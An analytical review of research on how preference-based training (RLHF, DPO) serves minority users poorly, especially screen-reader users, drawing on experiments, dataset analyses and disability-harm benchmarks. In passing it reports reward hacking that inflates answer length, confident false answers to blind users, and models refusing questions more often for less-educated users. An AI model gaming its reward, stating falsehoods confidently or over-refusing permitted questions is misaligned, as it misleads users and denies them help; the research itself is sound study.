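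Preference data may contain very few pairs of answers that show what a small group needs. Suppose a developer collects 50,000 prompts and one in a thousand, or 50, mentions a screen reader. If the two answers differ clearly in layout for a fifth of those, the reward model has ten pairs from which to learn what layout suits screen reader users, against thousands in which sighted raters preferred a table. A few careless labels among the ten could lead it to learn the opposite preference.

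Recruiting blind raters would not fill this gap if the vendor gave them the same prompts as everyone else. They would be more likely to raise their own needs if they wrote the prompts themselves.

In their distortion results, Gölz and colleagues analyze one prompt at a time and set aside how a model should infer preferences from similar prompts. In practice, that inference determines what happens to a group missing from the data, so the results don't cover this problem.

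### When pretraining could fill the gap

The reward model usually starts as a language model that has already read a great deal of text, probably including advice on web accessibility. It may therefore score the sentences higher after "I use a screen reader" without ever having seen a preference pair that mentions one. This is most likely when three things are true:

- The user states the condition, or it is in a stored profile. Brodkey and colleagues list custom instructions, settings and persistent memory as places where an assistant can find such facts.
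- People have often written about what the condition implies, as they have for screen readers.
- The preference data include related pairs, such as prompts asking for plain text or a one-line reply, which reward answers for respecting a stated limit.

A model is less likely to meet a need when the user doesn't mention it, or when it comes from a combination of circumstances that people rarely write about, such as sharing a cracked phone with two relatives and buying mobile data by the day. The model's training data may include facts about each circumstance but no example of a good answer for someone in all of them.

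Written advice can also mislead. A model that has learned to assume blind people can't use tables would not give tables to blind users who navigate well-marked ones fluently.

An assistant with the right information about a user must also be able to act on it. Wang, Peters and colleagues point out that adding a user's profile to the prompt relies on the model's existing ability to respond to it. In Kodandaram and colleagues' study, a user told ChatGPT that they were blind, but it still instructed them to click the green button.

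One possible reason is that, under the optimum formula, training multiplies an answer's starting odds, so an answer that the starting model almost never writes remains rare. If the answer starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance, a reward lead of 1 unit at β = 0.2 raises that to only about 1.5 percent.

A developer can easily test the reward model by scoring the table and the sentences after the bare question, then scoring both again with "I use a screen reader" added. If the gap between the scores stays the same, pretraining has not made up for the missing preference data. If the gap shifts in favor of the sentences, the developer would still need screen-reader users to judge whether the shift is the right size.

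### Experiments with simulated majorities and minorities

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested the outvoting effect by varying the relative sizes of two groups of raters, both played by GPT-4. One group wanted answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. For each ratio between the groups, the researchers trained a single reward model on the combined choices and used it to train an assistant. GPT-4 then compared the assistant's answers with those of the model before this training.

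| Majority to minority | Reward model agrees with majority | Reward model agrees with minority | Trained assistant wins, majority's standard | Trained assistant wins, minority's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |

Most of the minority's loss appears at a ratio of 2 to 1, when the minority is still a third of the raters. This would be expected under the Bradley-Terry model when two groups want opposite things about equally strongly, because the larger group then wins however small its majority. At every uneven ratio, the minority's win rate is below 50 percent, so training made the assistant worse by the minority's standard.

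The reward model's agreement with the minority falls steadily, but the win rates don't, perhaps because they come from only 50 prompts. The minority readers wanted expert prose, so the experiment shows what happens to an outnumbered group but doesn't suggest that real training favors simple language.

A smaller experiment with GPT-2 gave 80 percent of the weight to a majority preference for positive film reviews and 20 percent to a minority preference for short ones. The trained model wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. A review can be both short and positive, so a model could easily have satisfied both groups, but the pooled reward did little to encourage short reviews.

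A small group can lose out even when the majority doesn't outvote it, because a method that gives the group's reward full weight can still estimate it badly from a handful of comparisons. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) tested two methods designed to protect minorities and reduced the minority's share of the data from 20 to 1 percent. The minority's score fell by 12 percent under Chakraborty and colleagues' method and by 5.5 percent under the paper's new method.

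In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. A pooled reward model agreed with the best-served group 56.2 percent of the time and with the worst-served group 40.3 percent. The paper attributes this gap to majority dominance, but each group had 20 raters, so none was a majority. The model may also have learned very little, since its overall accuracy was 46.9 percent, worse than flipping a coin. The researchers didn't train an assistant with this reward model.

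### The synthetic villagers

In *Who Benefits from Alignment?* (2026), Berber and Oğuztüzün used a larger simulation to look for unequal benefits in a population modeled on the United States. They created 5,000 synthetic "villagers" with ages, incomes, education levels, jobs and personality traits, mostly based on census figures and psychological surveys. A language model played each villager in turn. It reacted to ten everyday problems, such as losing a job or arguing with friends, and wrote both a response the villager would agree with and one they would reject.

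This produced 50,000 preference pairs, which the researchers used to train Llama-3-8B with DPO. A compressed copy of the same model then scored, from 0 to 1, how closely answers from before and after training matched each villager's preferred response.

The clearest difference was between types of problem, with improvement 0.075 points lower for social and relationship problems than for financial and employment ones. Villagers with more education gained slightly more, by 0.0008 points per level. This effect is statistically significant, as even tiny effects can be with 50,000 scores, but it totals less than 0.01 points across all nine levels. For social problems alone, it was 0.0019 points per level, or less than 0.02 across all levels. Income and age had no significant effect in the main analysis.

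Berber and Oğuztüzün argue that the pattern compounds a disadvantage because social problems already bothered the villagers more than financial ones. Their regression table shows the opposite, with lower ratings for social problems on a scale where higher means more bothered. The comparison also uses only five problems of each type, and one of the social problems, needing social assistance, could as easily count as financial.

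The lack of an income effect is weak evidence that real poor users lose nothing, because the villagers' preferences are a language model's guesses about how someone with a given profile would feel. If the model wrote similar reactions for rich and poor villagers, training could not treat them differently. The education pattern remained stable when the researchers varied the judge's instructions, so it is less likely to be a quirk of one prompt, but they had not checked the preferences against real people.

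The villagers also had no disabilities or devices. Adding "blind" to their profiles would not have tested reading by ear, because the language model playing the villager would still have received the whole answer as text. It could predict that a blind person might dislike a table, but it could not lose its place while listening to one. Simulations of this kind can show how a training method treats preferences that the researchers have built in, but not how common those preferences are or how people are affected when a model's answers don't meet them.

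### Evidence from human judgements

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested hidden context on real labels from Anthropic's dataset, where some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They gave the trained reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into doing something harmful. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7 percent of cases, compared with 25.1 percent for a model trained on both sets of labels. Pooling the labels therefore weakened a strict standard that the harmlessness raters had applied clearly, though the two groups of raters differed in their instructions rather than their circumstances.

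Brodkey and colleagues simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. A pooled method with the best possible population-wide guarantee left the worst-served group with an average distortion of 1.28, meaning that a mix of coffees chosen for that group alone could have given it 28 percent more benefit. The researchers could measure this loss, which ordinary preference data doesn't allow, because the ratings recorded how much people liked each coffee.

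The closest evidence on AI answers comes from Imai and colleagues, who trained a small Llama model with DPO on PRISM and on the English part of Community Alignment. They measured how much more probable the model made the answer a rater chose than the one the rater rejected. In both datasets, this margin tended to be smaller than average for education groups with few raters. These groups supply few comparisons, so their margins barely affect the overall average.

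The researchers suggest that frequent but weak preferences can outweigh rare but strong ones during training. That could explain the pattern, but so could noisier labels or harder questions from the smaller groups. The test used 425 examples per dataset, so some groups' results must come from very few people. Nobody can repeat the comparison for blind raters, because neither dataset records disability.

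## What do models learn to treat as helpful, and whom does it fail?

The phone-contract example assumes that most raters prefer a formatted answer to plain sentences. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) measured which qualities raters reward in seven preference datasets, including Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, PRISM, Community Alignment and votes from Chatbot Arena. They used an algorithm to find these qualities, whereas earlier studies usually picked one in advance, such as politeness or humor, and measured its effect.

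They used a standard model to turn each answer in a pair into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content, then subtracted one list from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild each difference from 32 features, using about four for any pair. Because it uses so few at once, each feature tends to stand for something a person can recognize. A language model read five pairs in which a feature was strong and wrote a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". Another model checked the description against 300 other pairs.

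A regression then estimated how each feature affects an answer's chance of winning:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·z + c·d))

Here z is how much more of the feature appears in answer A than in answer B, and d is the difference in their word counts. The last term matters because bulleted answers are often longer, and without it a preference for length could look like a preference for bullets. The table gives some of the results as changes in win rate, the share of comparisons an answer wins.

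| Feature of the answer | Dataset | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, on-topic reply | Community Alignment | +36 |
| Paragraphs instead of bullet points | Community Alignment | −48 |
| Headings, lists and bold text | Chatbot Arena | +19 |
| Practical steps rather than advice about mindset | Community Alignment | +17 |
| Advice given at once, without a clarifying question | Anthropic | +7 |
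| Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | Anthropic | −14 |
| Answer depends on the person's preferences and circumstances | Community Alignment | +1 |
| Neutral, formal tone | PRISM | +9 |
| Refusal | Chatbot Arena | −31 |

Raters across the datasets rewarded direct answers and structured formatting, but they disagreed about tone and refusals. Chatbot Arena's voters liked an informal tone, while PRISM's participants disliked it more than any other trait the researchers compared. Anthropic's raters preferred answers that refused violent or illegal requests, while Arena voters mostly chose the answer that complied. Many developers mix these datasets and so train their models on conflicting preferences.

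The evidence on emojis is weaker. The paper's opening diagram illustrates the method with a 15 percent higher win rate for answers with emojis, but its comparison across datasets groups emojis with jokes and exclamations under informal tone. Raters' preference for emojis probably varies as much as their preference for informality.

Two of the smaller effects matter most for whether a model accounts for a user's constraints. An assistant that doesn't know whether someone uses a screen reader could ask, or it could explain how the best answer depends on the person's situation. Anthropic's raters tended to prefer answers that didn't ask, likely in part because a clarifying question gives the rater nothing to use yet. Community Alignment's raters were almost indifferent to whether an answer explained how it depended on circumstances. Training on such labels does little to reward a model for finding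 out what a user can and can't do.

Raters in Community Alignment also disagreed more about formatting than about any other feature. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent of them preferred paragraphs to lists. This preference varied with education, age and gender, though the analysis could not include disability or device. One rater gave ease of reading, rather than taste, as the reason for choosing a bulleted cycling route: "the list format helps me better read and understand the route planned".

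These results cover only English conversations about questions with no single correct answer, since the researchers removed mathematics and coding questions. The results are also correlational, so raters may have chosen bulleted answers for some other quality that often accompanies bullets. The researchers point out that a model can learn to write bullets either way.

### How strong is the preference for length?

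Human labels show a modest preference for longer answers. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) found that preferred answers were on average only about 5 percent longer than rejected ones in Anthropic's data, and about 8 percent longer in a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. Yet models trained on these datasets with DPO wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data. The weaker the penalty for differing from the starting model, the longer the answers became. The same sharpening turned a 66 percent preference for tables into a near-certainty in the phone example.

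More recent evidence is mixed. *Preferred, Not Safer*, a 2026 study of clinical answers, found that preferred answers were systematically longer than rejected ones, even when the extra length did not make them safer. *PIKA* (2025), a paper presenting a synthetic training dataset, examined a reward model's choices among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The answers the model chose were 7.5 percent longer than those it rejected. It picked the longest answer 30.8 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance, so length mattered but did not decide most choices.

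Some reward models even judge better when the correct answer is short. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems, where each had to score a correct solution above an incorrect one. Four were more accurate when the correct solution was the concise one. One of these four was right 81 percent of the time with concise correct solutions and 56 percent with wordy ones. But the fifth, built on an older kind of language model, was right 50 percent of the time with concise correct solutions and 84 percent with wordy ones.

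Answers can also get longer when training doesn't involve comparing pairs of answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions using written criteria, with another model checking which criteria each answer met. Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The gains were mostly in completeness and in criteria that an answer meets by including something, while conciseness, relevance and factual correctness declined. An answer can meet more of these criteria by mentioning more things. The researchers treat the link with length as a correlation, not a proven cause.

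### Formatting that a listener can't skim

A preference for structure is not necessarily bad for blind users, since most of those Kodandaram and colleagues interviewed shared it. *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* recommends headings or a table of contents so people can jump to the part they need. But many of its participants also liked Copilot's plain-text view, which they could read with only the arrow keys.

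Whether headings help a screen-reader user depends on how the application displays the answer. Models usually mark headings and bold text with Markdown symbols, such as number signs and asterisks. If the application converts the symbols into real headings, the user can move from one to the next. If it doesn't, the user may hear the symbols and have no headings to navigate by.

The problems with large or badly marked tables are well documented. Emojis plausibly cause problems too, but this is less certain. Screen readers generally speak an emoji's name, so if a list has a rocket before each of its eight items, the listener hears "rocket" eight times. A sighted rater can ignore the pictures. Some blind users may enjoy emojis in a friendly message but not want them in a list of phone contracts.

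### Long answers

An answer of 5,778 characters has roughly 960 English words. Read aloud at 180 words a minute, an ordinary speaking pace, it takes more than five minutes, compared with about two minutes for an answer of 2,086 characters. Experienced screen-reader users often listen much faster, but they still can't skim a paragraph as a sighted person does. On a phone that shows about 120 words at a time, the longer answer fills eight screens instead of three.

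A long answer uses little mobile data. Plain text of that length takes up about six kilobytes, while a three-megabyte photo is 500 times as large. Someone who pays for data by the day has more reason to worry about images, video and voice than about a wordy answer. Long text mainly takes up the reader's time, attention and memory.

Most of the documented evidence about people with cognitive or reading difficulties comes from their own accounts. Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) drew on workshops with more than 100 disabled people for *DisaBench*, a Microsoft test of disability-related harms. One of its twelve categories of harm is "digital strain", which covers output such as extremely long answers and inconsistent formatting. Kim, Tanase and Mallon argue that complex text strains readers with dyslexia even when they expect it. But only 12 of the 175 prompts target this category, and the study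 did not measure reading time or comprehension.

A complete answer can also harm someone who reads easily. One of their prompts comes from a person who feels unsafe leaving home and asks for a list of everything that could go wrong. A full, well-structured list answers the request directly but worsens the person's anxiety. A rater without agoraphobia could easily mark it as the better answer.

Shortening every answer would create other problems. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift. The researchers also surveyed 30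 published methods for correcting reward biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of side effect. People who need short answers would gain little if those answers were wrong more often.

### Confident answers that the user can't check

Anthropic's raters penalized uncertainty, and unwarranted confidence does more harm when the user can't check the answer against the thing it describes. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied this in daily life in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*. For two weeks in late 2024, 20 blind and low-vision people used an application that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They photographed something, heard a one-sentence description, and could then ask questions. The researchers collected 551 diary entries and judged for themselves how accurate the answers were.

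About 92 percent of the first descriptions contained no invented details, but the follow-up answers were much worse. The application correctly answered 311 (56.6 percent) of the 549 questions that could be answered from the photo. It gave false information in 122 cases (22.2 percent) and declined to answer in 59. The remaining cases were incomplete answers, ignored questions and technical failures.

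Questions about text and graphics were the most common and had some of the worst results, with false information in 54 of 156 answers. The errors included wrong cooking times and medicine dosages, which sound as plausible as the right ones. One participant asked whether a cheese had blue mold and was told that none was visible, but a friend nearby could see it.

Participants still found the tool valuable, rating their satisfaction at 4.13 out of 5 and their trust at 3.76. In an earlier diary study by some of the same researchers, satisfaction with older image-captioning software averaged only 2.76. But participants gave these high ratings despite frequent errors, which shows a limit of asking blind users for preferences. A blind rater comparing two descriptions of a photo knows which is easier to follow and more relevant to their task, but may not know which is true.

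### Advice that assumes money, time or privacy

Community Alignment offers some evidence that well-educated raters do not reward expensive advice. Its raters tended to reject answers that recommended luxury options. They liked practical steps, which can help a person with little time or money if that person is able to take them.

The dataset also shows how a cheap option can lose by accident. Answers that emphasized the environment had a win rate 34 points lower, which Movva and colleagues attribute largely to irrelevance, since the users had not asked about the environment. In one example, a user wanted ideas for a formal outfit. The winning answer began with a classic black tuxedo, while the losing one began with a remark about sustainability and then suggested renting an outfit or buying one second-hand. The rater may have disliked only the remark, but the label also counts against renting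 and buying second-hand, the only money-saving suggestions in either excerpt. The researchers warn that a reward model could learn to penalize environmental advice even on prompts where it matters. It could penalize mentions of cost in the same way when a user hasn't raised the subject, although nobody tested this.

The cycling route that one rater chose for its list format takes seven to ten days at 40 to 60 miles a day. Someone who asks for a bike tour probably has the time and fitness for one, so the assumption may be harmless here. It is less safe when a person asks how to cope with stress and is advised to take a weekend away, go to therapy and set aside an hour of quiet each morning. A parent with two jobs plausibly can't follow such advice, but the feature study doesn't measure how often models give it, or how often they recommend a clinic or shop to someone who has no way to get there.

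How people use these systems varies with income. In *The AI Gap* (2025), Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy surveyed 1,000 people from different socioeconomic backgrounds and collected 6,482 prompts they had written to language models. People of higher status wrote shorter, more abstract requests and asked more about subjects such as travel. People of lower status used more concrete language and more often included greetings and thanks. A prompt set written mainly by better-off people would therefore underrepresent some needs and some ways of asking. The study compares how people ask, so it can't show whether poorer users get worse answers.

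The assumption that users have a private room is better documented, at least for speech. Many participants in the diary study avoided asking follow-up questions in public because they didn't want to dictate them aloud. Someone who shares a bedroom, or who is on a bus and wants to ask about a medical letter, has the same problem with any assistant that works best by voice.

### Do models serve some groups worse?

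*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) is the broadest comparison across disabilities. It contains 234 neutral questions in six fields, including education, finance and healthcare, and nine versions of each that mention a type of disability, for a total of 2,106 such versions. One neutral question asks how parents can support their children's education at home, and one of its versions asks the same about children with vision impairments. The researchers put all the questions to 21 models and scored the answers with two automated measures of tone and a language model that judged relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity.

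The paper then counted how often a score fell by at least 5 percent when the question mentioned a disability. The judge's quality score fell that much in 23 percent of pairs for the best model and 57 percent for the worst, with GPT-4o at 49 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 29 percent. The tone scores fell in roughly half the pairs or more for nearly every model. According to the paper, questions about hearing, speech and mobility had the worst results.

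These percentages overstate the case because they count drops but not gains. Even if scores only fluctuated at random, a large share of pairs would show a drop, and a similar share would show a rise. In a separate test, however, the researchers found that Llama-3.1-8B's average score was significantly lower on questions about visual impairment. The tone results are harder to interpret, since a truthful answer about an impairment may contain more negative words than one about children in general. Many of the questions are also about disabled people rather than from them.

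The same Llama model suggested wheelchair accommodations for people with visual impairments and text-to-speech software for people with hearing impairments. Someone with the disability would spot these mistakes at once, but a teacher or employer asking on their behalf might not.

Kim and colleagues relied on human judgement instead. They put their 175 prompts to Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4, which gave 525 prompt-response pairs. Two of four annotators judged each pair harmful or safe without knowing which model had written the response. The annotators had personal experience of mobility impairments, neurodiversity, mental health conditions or low vision. They disagreed on 143 pairs (27.2 percent), and a fifth person settled these.

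After that, 23.6 percent of the responses counted as harmful. Just over half the prompts were deliberately hostile, so this figure does not estimate the harm rate in everyday use. The ordinary prompts are more informative, and led to harmful responses 13.9 percent of the time. In one case, a model told a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done. The harm rate was 37.3 percent for prompts about vision, 30.0 percent for hearing and speech, and 17.5 percent for neurodiversity and learning.

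The high figure for vision seems to conflict with Panda and colleagues' finding that hearing, speech and mobility fared worst. The two projects used different models, questions and definitions of failure, so neither ranking is likely to hold for AI in general. Kim and colleagues' prompts also have no neutral counterparts, so their test shows that models give disabled people harmful answers, but not how much less often other people would get them.

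Annotators agreed most about physical danger and stereotypes, and least about pity and answers that ignore a disability. The researchers attribute the disagreement to real differences within the disability community rather than to vague instructions. Adding one blind rater to a pool would therefore not settle what blind people find patronizing.

The best-known experiment on education and language, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), placed short invented biographies of the user before questions from two tests of factual knowledge and truthfulness. Three leading models of the time tended to do worse when the biography described a person with less education, weaker English or an origin outside the United States. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11 percent of questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native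 English speaker, compared with 3.6 percent without a biography. Developers have since replaced all three models. Real users also rarely introduce themselves this way, though an assistant with a memory could build a similar profile over time.

### Can users simply state their needs?

Users can write "I use a screen reader" or "keep it under 100 words" instead of relying on a model's defaults. This helps because no default suits everyone, and only the user knows whether they want a table today. The diary study gives this approach some support. Its application used a built-in prompt to request one sentence from GPT-4o that would be useful to a blind or low-vision person, and the descriptions were accurate and mostly well liked.

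Instructions don't always work, however, as ChatGPT's green-button reply showed. In the diary study, a participant asked how to change a printer's ink cartridge and requested an explanation suitable for a blind person. The answer was detailed, but its adaptations for a blind person included a false claim that the printer had braille markings.

Requests for brevity can fail too. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), which introduces a test of excess length, cites 2025 research in which models often used more words than necessary even when explicitly told to be concise.

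Disclosing a disability can also make an answer worse. In the AccessEval results, when a question named a disability, the answer sometimes included advice meant for a different one. Kim and colleagues describe a Deaf person who asked about careers and received a list of jobs that Deaf people can do. The model treated one relevant fact as the whole question. Someone who has had this experience may reasonably stop mentioning their disability.

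Users have to know what to ask for, phrase it well and notice when the model forgets. One participant in the diary study wrote that using the application "feels like pulling teeth to get all of the information" and preferred other tools that needed less prompting. This was partly because the researchers kept the first description to one sentence to encourage questions. Another participant, an artist, started 46 conversations, many of them to get more detail about their sculptures. A longer first description would sometimes have helped the first participant and would have saved the artist a few questions, but it would have slowed down anyone who only wanted to know what was in front of them.

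Saved preferences would reduce the repetition. They work better for stable needs, such as real headings instead of symbols, than for needs that depend on the place or task. They also help only people who know the setting exists and are willing to let a company store the information.

### Did the raters cause these failures?

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest that RLHF probably explains why GPT-4o answered questions much less reliably than it described photos. They argue that this training rewards answers that seem helpful, penalizes admissions of uncertainty, and takes place without enough input from blind people. Their explanation is plausible and fits the penalty for uncertainty in Anthropic's data, but they did not test it. The gap could also arise because reading small print from a blurred photo is harder than naming the object in it.

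Pretraining is one rival explanation. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on the same preference data with the same settings, changing only the language model they started from. They then used the reward models to score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Reward models built on Google's Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama favored words about individual achievement and freedom. This difference persisted throughout training, and the raters can't have caused it because their labels were the same in both cases. Single words about values are very different from the layout of a phone comparison, but a starting model's formatting tendencies could persist in the same way.

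Missing knowledge could explain other failures. Recommending text-to-speech software to a deaf person is a factual mistake that a hearing rater would reject after thinking about it briefly. Such errors can occur even when raters don't prefer bad advice, though a more varied pool of raters might catch more of them.

Some refusals are more likely to come from developers' written rules than from raters' preferences. In the diary study, GPT-4o declined to tell one participant someone's gender or eye color, but read out another participant's letter in full, including salary details. The researchers attribute such refusals to developers' decisions about safety. Chatbot Arena's users strongly dislike refusals, so ordinary voters are unlikely to be the source. Blind people's needs may still have been overlooked, but in the developer's policy discussion of privacy versus access rather than in the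 rater pool.

The tools that developers use to compare models can favor certain habits as well. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five language models as judges and found that most favored longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favored concise ones. A developer who used one of these judges to choose between two versions of an assistant could therefore end up with a wordier or terser product without changing any human labels. Automated safety checks can also miss harmful responses. When Kim and colleagues ran two standard classifiers on their responses, the classifiers flagged only 1 and 2 percent of those that annotators had judged harmful.

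Some evidence does suggest that raters' circumstances influence models' habits. Park and colleagues showed that training can turn a slight preference in the labels into a strong habit in the model. Movva and colleagues found that the preference for lists varies with education, age and gender. In DisaBench, each annotator gave the highest harm ratings to prompts in categories close to their own disability. This is direct evidence that a rater's circumstances can affect a judgement, but it comes from four people who were rating harm rather than choosing the more helpful of two answers. Each finding supports one step between a rater's situation and a model's habits, but none covers the whole process.

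No published study appears to have changed only the raters' abilities or circumstances and then measured what the trained model treats as helpful. To do so, researchers would give screen-reader users and an equal number of sighted raters the same prompts and pairs of answers, on a page that works for both groups. They would then train one model on each group's labels, from the same starting point, and compare how often each model wrote tables or asked a question before answering, and how long its answers were. They would also need a second sighted group to measure how much two models differ when their raters read in the same way.

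A simpler version would analyze only the labels. Movva and colleagues tested whether a feature's effect differed between groups by adding a separate adjustment for each group to their regression and checking whether the predictions improved. Researchers could use the same test to compare people who listen to answers with people who look at them, if a preference dataset recorded how its raters read.

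## Can other people or models stand in for missing raters?

Collecting such a dataset would take many raters who listen to answers, and most developers have few or none. Some therefore use proxy raters, which are people or models that judge on behalf of a group they don't belong to. A sighted person might score descriptions for blind users, or a language model might pick the answer it predicts a blind user would prefer.

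Raters from small groups are expensive to recruit. If 2 percent of a workforce has difficulty seeing, a vendor must screen about 5,000 people to find 100 who do. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2025) collected two or three ratings for each of 2,112 items in VL-Guide, a dataset of walking directions that AI models wrote from photographs of streets and rooms. To supply all of these ratings, the six blind and low-vision people in the study's first round would each have had to give at least 700.

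The task can also put raters at risk, since someone who tests a wrong direction by following it could walk into traffic. The researchers cite surveys in which roughly 40 percent of legally blind people had an accident or fall at least once a month. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) argue that expecting disabled people to keep correcting everyone else's language divides the work unfairly, even if they are paid.

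Some judgements also need a sighted person, such as whether the door in a photograph is really on the left.

### Walking directions and the loss of "fear"

VL-Guide used proxies for blind people before anyone rated a description. For each photograph, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini generated requests that a blind person might make, such as help reaching the other side of the street. Then 24 sighted people removed the unlikely ones. Two reviewers checked each request and agreed 62 percent of the time.

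The guidelines required these reviewers to reject requests that relied on color or sound, "which are difficult for a BLV person to perceive." Blindness doesn't affect hearing, and one of the study's participants listed audible pedestrian signals as a main navigation aid. The rule may have had a better reason, since nobody can check a sound in a still photograph. But it shows how a sighted team's assumption can remove a need from the prompts. Blind participants later checked the quality of the requests, but they couldn't restore any that had been left out.

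The six people in the first round rated descriptions on five qualities, in interviews of 60 to 90 minutes. They wanted a brief overview followed by details, with directions and distances in steps or meters, and disliked general warnings to watch out for cars. In a second round, four people, two of them new, strongly preferred descriptions in this format but still disagreed about how much detail to include.

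For the large dataset, 25 sighted people rated seven qualities, because the researchers accepted that sighted people could not judge what a blind person would feel.

| Quality that blind and low-vision people rated | What sighted people rated for the large dataset |
|---|---|
| Fear | Safety of the actions; absence of invented content |
| Actionability | Accuracy of directions; accuracy of distances |
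| Sufficiency | Sufficiency |
| Conciseness | Conciseness |
| Overall quality | Overall quality |

The new accuracy checks are good tasks for a proxy. A description starts with five points and loses one for each direction that doesn't match the photograph. The safety scale also reflects one of the blind participants' preferences by deducting a point for a general warning about cars.

The checks also found errors that ratings of fear could miss. The blind participants had found the early descriptions reassuring and easy to act on, but in the later dataset of descriptions from similar models, sighted raters often found wrong directions and distances. A calm description with such errors can send someone the wrong way, which is more dangerous than making them nervous. The raters marked nearly 1,000 responses for invented, irrelevant, repeated or badly ordered content.

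Correct directions can still frighten a person, perhaps by listing four obstacles before the first turn or by choosing a busy crossing over a longer, quieter route. Nobody scored the directions in the large dataset for how frightening they were, and accuracy scores are a poor substitute.

Sufficiency scores measured different things for blind and sighted raters. Blind participants could say whether they had enough information, while sighted raters had to guess whether a blind person would. Sighted raters often thought the descriptions lacked something. Sufficiency required the most guesswork from them, but it also had the strongest correlation with their overall scores, at 0.85.

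The blind panel was also narrow. Of the eight people who took part in either round, seven were men, seven were between 48 and 55, and none listed a guide dog. Guide dog users may want different directions than cane users do, and Kim, An and colleagues leave that difference for future work.

### Sighted teachers guessing what blind people find useful

The Sightation project asked sighted people to assess diagram descriptions rather than write them. Kang and colleagues cite earlier research in which chart descriptions by sighted crowdworkers were less useful to blind readers than to sighted ones. They therefore had AI models describe school science diagrams. Thirty sighted people compared and rated four descriptions for each of about 1,000 diagrams, and the researchers used these judgements to train small models.

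Seventeen teachers from schools for the blind, eight blind and nine sighted, checked the results. The sighted teachers were about as well informed as a proxy can be, and most had taught for 20 years or more. Yet in one comparison, they and their blind colleagues ranked two models in opposite orders. One was a large model with no extra training. The other was about a tenth of its size, trained on sighted people's assessments and given question-and-answer pairs about each diagram as a guide.

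| Average rating out of 5 | Large untrained model | Small trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness to blind people, as sighted teachers estimated it | 3.35 | 2.98 |
| Usefulness as a summary, blind teachers | 3.95 | 4.30 |
| Usefulness for multiple-choice questions, blind teachers | 3.70 | 4.55 |
| Usefulness for open-ended questions, blind teachers | 3.70 | 4.45 |
| Succinctness, sighted teachers | 2.95 | 3.18 |
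| Succinctness, blind teachers | 3.60 | 4.55 |

Both groups found the small model more succinct, but only the blind teachers found it more useful. The paper reports seven comparisons between two kinds of description that both groups rated. The groups agreed on which kind was more succinct in six comparisons, but on which was more useful in only three, if we average the blind teachers' three usefulness ratings. Sighted people could apparently recognize a concise description without knowing how much concision would matter to a listener.

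Several of these differences are below a tenth of a point, and the paper gives no measure of agreement on individual descriptions. With eight blind teachers spread over at least seven comparisons, each average probably reflects only one or two people. The teachers were also to some extent proxies for pupils, since they were judging classroom material. All of them had the most severe level of blindness, and a pupil with some remaining sight might want something else.

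Training on the sighted assessments did help in one case, raising the blind teachers' ratings of the smallest model by about half a standard deviation on average. It made almost no difference for the model in the table, so something else probably explains why the blind teachers liked that model's descriptions. The paper's introduction reports a gain in usefulness of 1.67 standard deviations, more than twice the highest average in its tables.

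Proxies can therefore produce useful training data and still predict the target group's preferences poorly. A developer who had asked only the sighted teachers would have chosen the wrong model for the blind ones.

### Disabled people and GPT-4o on ableist language

Smith and colleagues compared human and AI judgements of ableist language, wording that demeans or stereotypes disabled people. GPT-4o wrote seven short stories, each about someone with a different kind of disability. The researchers then asked 110 disabled people to mark ableist phrases in the story closest to their own experience, explain the problem and suggest a correction.

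These participants often disagreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, ranged from 0.18 to 0.40 across the stories. In one sentence, a blind woman feels a sense of accomplishment as the smell of her coffee fills the room. A third of participants called this ableist, so a proxy would have agreed with some disabled people and contradicted others, whichever verdict the proxy reached.

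The researchers merged the responses into one set of notes per story, keeping every phrase that at least two people had flagged for a similar reason. GPT-4o also annotated the stories on its own. Just over 100 other disabled people then rated both sets, believing that AI had produced both. They agreed with each set about 72 percent of the time. GPT-4o's notes were preferred by 44 percent and the human ones by 23 percent, while 33 percent had no preference.

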